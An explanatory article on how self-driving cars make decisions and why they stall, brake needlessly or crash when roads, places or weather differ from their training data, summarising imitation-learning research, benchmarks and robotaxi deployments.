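# Self-driving cars in human traffic: how changing roads lead to stalls, needless braking and crash risk

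## How does a self-driving car decide what to do?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. It gets the positions of other road users from sensors and the layout of the street from a stored map. Much of its skill comes from recordings of driving. Engineers use these to tune neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They then install the tuned networks in the car, where the weights stay fixed until the next update.

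Streets change as crews close lanes, snow covers the markings, or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Some self-driving cars stall or brake wrongly because the street no longer matches the conditions their software was designed for. Others do so for different reasons, such as a fallback rule or a lost phone connection. To tell these causes apart, we need to understand fairly precisely what happens between a sensor reading and a turn of the steering wheel.

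### Who is driving, and where

The usual classification of driving automation comes from SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels based on how the driving is divided between the person and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Getting out of trouble | Where it works |
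|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Levels 1 and 2, although SAE International's standard uses the name only for Level 1. The system may steer and brake for an hour at a stretch, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. A robotaxi is Level 4 because it carries paying passengers with no human driver responsible for the driving. The levels describe the intended roles of the human and the system, not how well the system performs. Under the standard, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is therefore still the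 driver. The standard also advises against the term "self-driving", which remains in wide use.

Tesla's robotaxis in California have safety drivers behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, while in Texas the company runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Only the cars in Texas are robotaxis in the strict sense.

The word "limited" in the table's last column refers to the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times in which a system's makers designed it to drive itself and allow it to do so. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Companies can expand or narrow these limits. In October 2026, Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk explained that the company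 was still working on the problem of pets that are hard to see at night (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, let its cars use freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas until November 2026, when it paused all freeway driving after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

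Waymo runs by far the largest US service. In February 2026, the company reported 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week in *Advice, not control* (2026). By late October it claimed more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. The company also gave the count of 13 areas in November, so the definition of an area evidently varies. The only figure for the October fleet, about 4,000 cars, comes from another outlet's unnamed sources, cited in Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The firmest number comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger service in the state. Its data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit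 A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If the regulator's count and the company's are comparable, about seven in ten Waymo rides take place in California.

Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registration does not show how many carry passengers on a given day. Amazon's Zoox gained a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicles and was due to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in October. Its San Francisco rides remained free and ran between a few chosen places. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities worldwide after 2025. Waymo's 3,000 a few weeks later would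 be well under half of that.

### One left turn, step by step

One example is an unprotected left turn in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the car has to cross the oncoming lane in a gap between other vehicles. The figures that follow are invented.

In the classical design, a chain of separate programs decides what the car does. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists them in order as perception, prediction, planning and control. The chain starts with data from the sensors. Waymo's cars carry cameras, which pick up signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; and radar, which measures speed and works through heavy rain or fog. The cars also use a high-definition map that records lane geometry and details such as the position of stop lines, so the onboard programs do not have to work all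 of that out on arrival.

*Perception* turns the raw readings into a list of objects. Here the list contains an oncoming car 60 metres away travelling at 15 metres per second, another car 90 metres behind it at the same speed, and a pedestrian standing at the kerb of the street the robotaxi is about to enter.

*Prediction* estimates what everything on that list will do over the next several seconds. Both cars will probably go straight on, and the pedestrian has a 6 per cent chance of stepping onto the crossing.

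*Planning* then compares possible paths and speeds, such as going now, creeping forward or waiting. Suppose the robotaxi needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane and its engineers require another 1.5 seconds of margin, for a total gap of 5.5 seconds. The nearer car will arrive in 60 ÷ 15 = 4 seconds, so the robotaxi cannot go now. Once that car has passed, the next is 90 ÷ 15 = 6 seconds away, which is long enough. But if the pedestrian steps out halfway through the turn, the robotaxi must stop with its tail in the oncoming lane. Suppose the engineers allow at most a 5 per cent chance of this. If the chance is 6 per cent, the planner makes the robotaxi wait, even though the gap in traffic is long enough.

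*Control* converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a push on the accelerator or the brake. The whole chain repeats many times a second, so the planner can drop a plan before the car finishes carrying it out.

Two of the invented numbers, the 1.5-second margin and the 5 per cent limit, largely determine what the car does here. With the same sensors, map and traffic, the car would have gone through the gap if the limit had been 7 per cent, and would have waited even without the pedestrian if the margin had been 2.5 seconds. A passenger who watches the robotaxi sit through a clear gap might think it had failed to detect something, when it had detected everything and waited because of a threshold.

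### One network in place of the chain

Chains of this sort are weak where one program passes its results to the next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception program can score well on detecting objects even though the score has little to do with good planning, and that a prediction program can forecast futures that are no use to the planner. In the example above, the planner received only the pedestrian's position and a percentage. If she was looking at her phone, that detail may have been lost between the two programs.

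The alternative is to train a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. The basic method is imitation learning, in which a model is trained to copy human drivers. To teach left turns, engineers would collect many thousands of recorded ones, run the network on each, measure how far its path is from the human driver's, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. The network ends up with some margin like the 1.5 seconds because the drivers in the recordings kept one, but that margin is spread across the weights rather than typed in by an engineer.

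Early networks of this kind computed a steering angle from the camera image alone. At a junction, however, the same image could go with a left turn, a right turn or driving straight on. Designers therefore added the navigation command as an input, an approach called conditional imitation learning.

A single network avoids the problems of passing information between separate programs, but it is harder to repair. When a modular car misjudges a turn, an engineer can check whether the 6 per cent estimate was wrong and repair only the prediction program. A pure sensor-to-steering network contains no such number. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the pure version for this reason, though Waymo is defending its own product. Guan and colleagues, who have no car to sell, take a milder view. They conclude that most systems now called "end-to-end"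 keep plenty of internal structure, and that what matters is whether their designers trained and tested that structure for safe planning.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that combines several components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower one, a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text), handles rare scenes. In the paper's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the slower component can still produce a signal favouring another route. Another network takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate program then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

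Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems in much the same way. If so, the popular debate between hand-written rules and neural networks is largely over. But the mixture of the two makes it harder to explain why a car has stopped. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell whether the network proposed a stop or proposed a path that the check rejected.

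### What stays fixed when the car sets out

In symbols, the software computes

path = f(x, m; θ)

where x is the current sensor data together with the route, m is the map and θ stands for the weights, along with the rules and thresholds that engineers have written around them. During a ride x changes from moment to moment. θ does not.

The learning happens outside the car. Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that fit. Another program searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour. Engineers build training examples from what it finds, retrain the models, test the result in simulation, and release the new version only after it passes the company's safety review. If a car handles a strange junction badly one morning, that experience may improve a later release, but the car won't have learned from it by that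 afternoon.

A self-driving car constantly measures the lorry in front of it, but the rule that turns those measurements into a response is fixed. This rule is the car's "fixed picture of the world". It includes whatever traffic patterns the car learned in training, such as how soon pedestrians tend to step out or what a green light usually implies.

Waymo treats its map as a prior, a starting assumption that the sensors can override, and says it updates its maps continuously. There is still a delay. If a crew closes a lane, the cones can appear in the camera image well before the closure appears on the map, and until then the software has to reconcile contradictory inputs.

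People can also step in during a ride. In remote assistance, staff respond to requests from a driverless car or suggest a path, but they don't steer it. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In Waymo's service, the car's software sends the request and can reject the advice, and staff do not watch any vehicle continuously. About 70 staff were on duty at any moment in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo put the median one-way network delay at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Such delays are harmless when staff are identifying a bag, but would be a concern if they had to brake the car.

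In remote driving, a distant person works the steering and brakes directly. Companies differ in how they use it. Of 36 incident reports on Tesla's robotaxi programme, five involved a car under a remote operator's control, according to Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce*, a Romanian report on filings to the US authorities. The two from August 2026 happened at about walking pace or less, with no passengers aboard. At Waymo, only a US-based response team can move a car remotely, and only after the car has stopped, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

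When advice does not come or does not help, the car falls back on the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that it enters when it cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, the system has to reach that state without human help. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request, Aurora's driverless lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The standard requires less, since a car can also reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path. "Minimal risk" describes the aim of the manoeuvre, so a car that stops in a live lane can meet the definition and still block a bus or an ambulance.

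### When the street no longer matches the training data

Engineers call a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. To state it precisely, let x be the input, as before, and let y be the right response, for instance "wait" or "turn". The training data contain some mix of inputs and responses, which a joint probability distribution P(x, y) describes. The streets on a given day have a distribution of their own. There is a shift whenever

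P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

Any joint distribution of inputs x and responses y splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), either of which can change. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which response is right for a given input.

In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes. Suppose snow falls on a junction that the car has crossed many times. Again with invented figures, 1 per cent of the training examples showed snow, but 70 per cent of the car's inputs on this January morning do. The correct response to a snowy junction hasn't changed, and the car should still leave a longer gap because braking takes longer. But the model has seen few examples of snowy junctions, so its output there may be poor.

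In concept shift, the input stays the same but the right action changes. Suppose the car is at the same junction in clear weather, with a green light and an empty oncoming lane. In the training data, drivers turned in 97 per cent of such cases (another invented figure). Today an officer on the corner is holding traffic back, so the share of such cases in which turning is right has dropped to zero.

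Whether the officer's gesture causes a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on what x contains. Suppose x is the short list that a perception program passes on, with the state of the light and the positions of vehicles. That list leaves out the gesture, so the same list now calls for a different response, which is a concept shift. If x is the full camera image, it includes the gesture, and obeying the officer was always the right response to it. The difficulty is then that such images are rare, which makes it a covariate shift. Waymo takes this second view when it describes an officer's hand signals as far outside the standard training data and hands them to its vision-language model.

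Software can, at least in principle, detect a covariate shift, because the inputs differ from its training data. It cannot detect a pure concept shift from its inputs alone, because they look like the ones it handled correctly before the change. More recordings of snow will help a model drive in snow. But if the rule at a junction has changed, the model needs new examples or an added input that contains the missing fact, however many old recordings it has.

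A car can be inside its operational design domain and still meet a situation outside its training distribution. People write the domain as a list of permitted conditions, while the training distribution depends on what the recordings happened to contain. For example, a city street at noon in dry weather may meet every condition on the list, but a burst water main can turn it into something that no recording showed. SAE International illustrates remote assistance with a similar case, in which a car inside its domain meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round them.

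In all these examples, a change in the street causes the shift. A model trained by imitation can also cause a shift itself, by making a small error that moves the car to a position the human drivers in the recordings were never in.

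## Why does a model that matches recorded driving go wrong on the road?

Suppose engineers train a network to copy an hour of good human driving recorded on a straight road. When the network takes over, it makes a small steering error that leaves the car, say, 30 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre. The car should steer back, but the human driver was rarely that far off centre, so the recording contains few examples of steering back. The network's next output is therefore more likely to be wrong than its last. If it is wrong, the car drifts further and the camera images look even less like the recording.

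This is a covariate shift that the model causes itself, so it can happen on a street that has not changed since the recording. A new place, new weather or different traffic adds to the shift.

### How far small errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Applied to driving, their analysis splits a drive into T steps, and the model chooses an action at each one. Each step has a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The error rate ε is the chance that the model's action differs from the human's, averaged over the steps and measured in the situations the human met.

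If errors did not compound, each would spoil at most one step, and the whole drive would have at most Tε spoiled steps on average.

But ε describes only the situations in the recording. After a first error, the car may be somewhere the human never was, and there ε puts no limit on how often the model errs. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, so a single error can cost up to T. The chance that the drive contains an error at all is at most Tε. Multiplying the two gives

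extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

A 100-second drive with ten decisions a second has T = 1,000 steps. Suppose the error rate is ε = 0.00001, an invented figure that means one wrong decision in 100,000. If errors don't compound, they spoil at most 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 steps per drive on average. If they do compound, the average can reach 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.00001 = 10. About 99 drives in 100 contain no error, but an error at the very start of the remaining one could spoil all 1,000 of its steps, which is 10 per drive across the hundred. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the average without compounding to 0.02 and quadruples the average with compounding to 40.

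T²ε is a worst-case bound, so the actual extra cost may be lower. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this bound, so no better guarantee holds for all problems. Most roads leave more room to recover from a mistake. They also prove that the extra cost is at most uTε if one wrong action adds no more than u to the cost when an expert drives from then on. If an expert could always recover within two seconds, u would be 20 steps and the bound in the example would be 0.2. For this second result, however, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the model's own driving leads to, which can't be measured from a recording of human driving.

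One remedy is to collect those situations and train on them. Ross and colleagues do this with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model first trains on an expert's driving. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the model and repeat.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. With plain imitation, more laps of human demonstration did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

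In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the model trained only on demonstrations often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's later rounds of training included those positions, and the model learned to get unstuck.

Both tests used simple linear models in games. On a real road, the expert would have to label moments when the car is already heading for a kerb or another vehicle, and nobody can safely collect many such moments.

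### Copying the wrong cue

A model can also match a recording for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from a camera inside the car. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The first network can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. But when this network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it can't use the light to decide when to start braking, and it drives worse than the second network despite having more information.

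This mistake, called causal confusion, is hard to catch because the light and the braking occur together in both the training and test recordings.

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and added the previous action to the model's input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Models given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in unseen demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when they played.

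The paper also reproduces another group's driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. But when driving in the game, it covered only about half the distance the other network did, needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. The training included disturbances to the expert's driving, an approach similar to DAgger, so practice in recovering had not removed the problem.

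De Haan's team proposes training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, letting it drive with different subsets, and keeping the one that drives best. This took tens of trial runs on the simpler tasks, but the team did not try it on realistic driving. Later work looked for less demanding methods. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that targets the most common misleading cue, the model's previous action, and needs no trial driving during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the starting state to find which inputs to mask, though they demonstrate this on two small control problems, not on cars.

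### Why a stopped car may stay stopped

The car's own speed can mislead a model in much the same way as the brake light. In an invented example, a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while recording ten images a second. Its speed is zero in all 300 images. The driver stays put in the first 299 and moves off in the last. A network that ignores the traffic light and always stays put at zero speed is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

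On the road, that network keeps the car stopped when the light turns green. The next input still has a speed of zero, so the network repeats the mistake until something outside the model ends the wait. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem.

The researchers measured inertia in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An expert program with full knowledge of the simulation drove around one virtual town, and the researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of its driving. They then tested the networks on set routes in that town and in a second one. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit without any attempt to use the throttle.

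These failures became more common with more training data. In the second town, in unfamiliar weather and with no other traffic, the share of runs that timed out rose from 4 per cent after training on 10 hours of driving to 42 per cent after training on 100, while successful runs fell from 91 to 55 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the extra hours mostly repeat a few common behaviours, so the data set grows faster than its variety.

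However, in the second town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the larger data set. Results also depended heavily on the random seed used in training. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. The experiment therefore shows that more data can make stalling worse, but not that it usually will.

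The team partly fixed the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This pushes the visual part of the network to pick up cues such as free road ahead or the colour of a light, so the network relies less on the measured speed. In the second town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. These were small networks in a simulator, and a robotaxi on a real street may stall for quite different reasons.

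### Why a good score on recordings proves little

The simplest way to test a driving model is to show it a recorded scene and measure how far its proposed path lies from the human driver's. This is an open-loop test, because the recorded car follows the human's path whatever the model proposes. Drift can't build up, and a network that never moves off from a red light is scored wrong on just one image in 300. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its output affects what happens next.

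*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on nuPlan, a benchmark that draws 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of real driving. *NuPlan* (2021) defines two versions of the closed-loop test. In one, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and in the other, they react to the car. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop column is for the reactive version.

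| Planner | How it chooses a path | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the route's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with a choice among 15 simulated paths | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a learned correction beyond the first two seconds | 84 | 92 |

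PDM-Open has the best open-loop score although it has no information about other road users. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old and consists largely of one formula for the car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, s* the safety margin, a the maximum acceleration and δ an exponent that engineers choose by hand. On an empty road the car accelerates at close to a. It stops accelerating as v approaches v₀ or as s shrinks to s*. When Dauner and colleagues cut a from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, the open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and the closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

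One scenario shows how a planner can score worse than another in open loop but better in closed loop. IDM took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but half a second into the closed-loop simulation it was already extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road.

In the last two rows of the table, PDM-Hybrid's learned correction doubles the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drives. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a proposed path, and the correction applies only after that.

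The table is weaker evidence that rule-based planners are better than learned ones. The planners received perfect information about the objects around them, and PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that learned planners did well in open loop and struggled in closed loop. It warns that the reactive cars follow a model similar to IDM, which may favour an IDM planner.

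Planners in nuPlan start from a list of objects and a map. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a similar weakness in tests of networks that start from camera images. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Ego-MLP received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and heading angle, and a driving command.

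A blind network, which received no camera images, predicted positions over the next three seconds that were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. UniAD, a camera-based system, averaged 0.46 metres when it also received the car's own motion. Both had a collision rate of 0.37 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the blind network's results largely to the data, since 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight on, where carrying on as before is usually right. But the blind network's predicted paths crossed the edge of the road more often, at a rate of 2.9 per cent against UniAD's 1.6 per cent.

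They also fed blank images to VAD, another camera-based system. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths were barely worse. When they instead changed its speed input to 100 metres per second, the paths became wildly impractical. The open-loop score had not shown how little this system used its cameras for planning.

Open-loop scores can also underrate a model. Guan and colleagues point out that these scores often penalise a good path for differing from the human driver's, for example by passing a parked van a moment later.

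### What closed-loop tests found in 2025 and 2026

Networks have improved a good deal since these studies, and researchers now test more of them in closed loop. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the default benchmark for end-to-end networks is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results for 15 systems. UniAD completed 16 per cent of the routes without an infraction, and DiffRefiner, the best system on this measure, completed 71 per cent. The benchmark's designers chose the routes to be hard, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday driving.

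The old open-loop measure, distance from the human's path, still did not predict these closed-loop scores. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. The seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

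A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, was much better at predicting closed-loop scores. It scores each proposed path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress along the route. Across eight systems, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and only 0.45 for the collision score, partly because all eight systems scored at least 97.8 out of 100 on collisions.

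SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems but ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to its caution, which they believe led to penalties for slow driving. That is plausible, but they also say that the scoring protocol used for these figures counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The cause remains uncertain because the comparison covers only eight systems and takes its results from different papers.

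*DriveHierarchy* (2026) studied vision-language models, the kind of network that Waymo uses for rare scenes. The most basic open-loop tests checked whether the models could locate things in a scene, and scores on these had a rank correlation of 0.66 with closed-loop driving scores. For tests of higher-level reasoning, the correlation was only 0.42, so a model that explains a traffic scene well may still drive through it badly.

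Open-loop scores can still be useful to a company that keeps refining one design. Wang's team cites Waymo research in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as data and computing power grew. This relationship held within one family of networks but not across families.

The newest benchmarks try to combine realistic images with closed-loop testing, in which the model's driving affects what happens next. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, uses three that reconstruct real scenes and render the view from wherever the model has driven. In one of them, AlpaSim, the other road users still follow their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

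### Training beyond the recording

DAgger needs an expert to label the model's mistakes. De Haan and colleagues observe that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained driving model gets into.

One alternative is to add artificial mistakes to the training data. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2019), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, took recorded drives, shifted the car away from its true position and computed a smooth path back to the original route, so the network could train on recoveries that no human had needed to perform. It also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, because pure imitation treats all deviations from the human's path alike. In the paper's simulations, networks trained on these altered drives coped better with being pushed off course than a plain imitator did.

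*ChauffeurNet* also dealt with the copying of past actions, by randomly hiding inputs that could reveal what the car had just done during training. When de Haan's team tried this technique on their own tasks, it helped on the two simplest and on one of three Atari games, but less than their search for the true causes did.

While recording, Codevilla and colleagues nudged the expert program's steering for between half a second and two seconds at a time, then trained their networks only on the corrections that followed. The networks still suffered from inertia, failing to move off after a stop. A network can learn from steering corrections how to return to its lane, but it needs different examples to learn to move off at a green light.

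Reinforcement learning drops the requirement to match a human at every step. The model drives in a simulator and receives a reward for safe progress, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward actions more likely. It therefore learns from situations its own errors create. Rewards alone can produce legal but strange driving, so engineers usually combine them with imitation. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined simple rewards with imitation of a large set of recorded urban drives. In simulated tests of the company's own method, the researchers reported the clearest gains in the hardest scenarios, while imitation alone already did well in ordinary ones.

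An earlier comparison in CARLA suggests that an imitation network's design and training can matter as much as adding reinforcement learning. In light traffic, in a new town and new weather, an imitation network completed 42 per cent of its routes, and CIRL, which added reinforcement learning to imitation, completed 62 per cent. The imitation network that Codevilla's team built reached 90 per cent without reinforcement learning, with a deeper image network, different training data and the speed-prediction task.

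By 2026, most developers of end-to-end networks were adding a second stage of training after imitation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says this stage is meant to improve closed-loop behaviour, and notes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that most of this second stage still uses recorded situations, even when it involves reinforcement learning. The network proposes a path, a program scores it, and the next example again starts from a recorded situation. This training can teach a network that a path would hit the kerb, but it doesn't give the network practice in continuing to drive after its own mistakes.

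## How much does performance drop when the place, weather or traffic changes?

A driving model can fail even when it has made no earlier mistake, because a new city or a snowfall changes its inputs. To measure the effect, researchers train a model on one set of scenes and test it on another that differs in a known way. The drops in performance they report range from almost nothing to complete failure.

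### A new city

The recordings in the nuPlan benchmark come from American cities and Singapore. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners designed for nuPlan on 1,182 scenarios that drones had recorded in San Francisco and four German cities. In each scenario, the planner controlled one of the recorded cars in closed loop for 15 seconds, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The planners received the exact positions of everything around them, so faulty perception cannot explain the drop in performance.

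In the table, the scores for familiar and new cities run from 0 to 100, and the last two columns refer to the new cities.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Distance covered, % of the human's | Scenarios without an at-fault collision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | Not applicable | 96 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 73 | 83 | 89 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 48 | 50 | 89 |
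| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 37 | 49 | 79 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 93 | 37 | 39 | 89 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84 | 34 | 36 | 86 |

Much of the loss comes from cars that hardly moved. PlanTF covered less than a fifth of the human driver's distance in 48 per cent of the new scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for PDM-Closed and 9 per cent for CaRL.

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners fail dangerously more often than the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which fails cautiously. Their figures clearly support this only for Diffusion Planner, which caused a collision in 21 per cent of scenarios. PLUTO's collision record is about the same as PDM-Closed's, and all three imitation planners covered less distance than PDM-Closed.

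This test changed more than the city. The new scenes contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. The researchers also loosened several scoring limits, because under the original ones even the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65. One town, Sindelfingen, has a large effect on the average because it supplies 490 of the scenarios. PLUTO scored 12 there, compared with 46 to 62 in the other cities. When the researchers let nearby vehicles react to the car, PLUTO's overall score rose from 37 to 63.

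CaRL's performance dropped the least. Its training rewarded progress, safety and comfort, which the benchmark also scores, and gave it practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a system will do this well. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three reinforcement learning methods, all trained in a single CARLA town. In four other towns, they succeeded on average in only 14, 7 and 6 per cent of their runs.

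Networks that start from camera images lose accuracy too. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an open-loop test of one such network, SparseDrive, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in Singapore. Adapting the network to the new images during the test recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the lost path accuracy. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the usual nuScenes test includes both cities in both the training and test data, so it would not show this loss.

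Models that predict other vehicles' movements have the same weakness. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted several public datasets to a common format, with tracks of equal length and evenly spaced map points, to reduce the effect of format differences. Prediction models still lost a good deal of accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

A new place does not always reduce performance. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes two imitation-learning methods that trained in one town in the CARLA simulator and then completed nearly every task in a second. The same methods succeeded in only 20 and 8 per cent of runs at roundabouts, which the training town lacked. Performance evidently depends more on what a new place contains than on its being new.

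### Weather and light

Few studies separate weather from place, and the motion-prediction part of *Shifts* (2021) changed both. It uses 600,000 ten-second scenes from the test cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Its models trained on dry days in Moscow and then predicted traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, in scenes that included rain and snow. Each model predicted up to five paths for a vehicle, and the error was the average distance between the closest of these and the true path. For a single model, this error rose by 31 per cent, from 0.83 to 1.08 metres, and the error at the end of the five-second forecast rose by 40 per cent. In another set of places, two of them Russian, the average error rose by only 17 per cent.

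Place and precipitation change together in this comparison, so it does not separate their effects. It also does not isolate the effect of darkness, because the standard split ignores the time of day. Many prediction datasets could not be used for such a test because they contain only tracks and maps, not weather or time.

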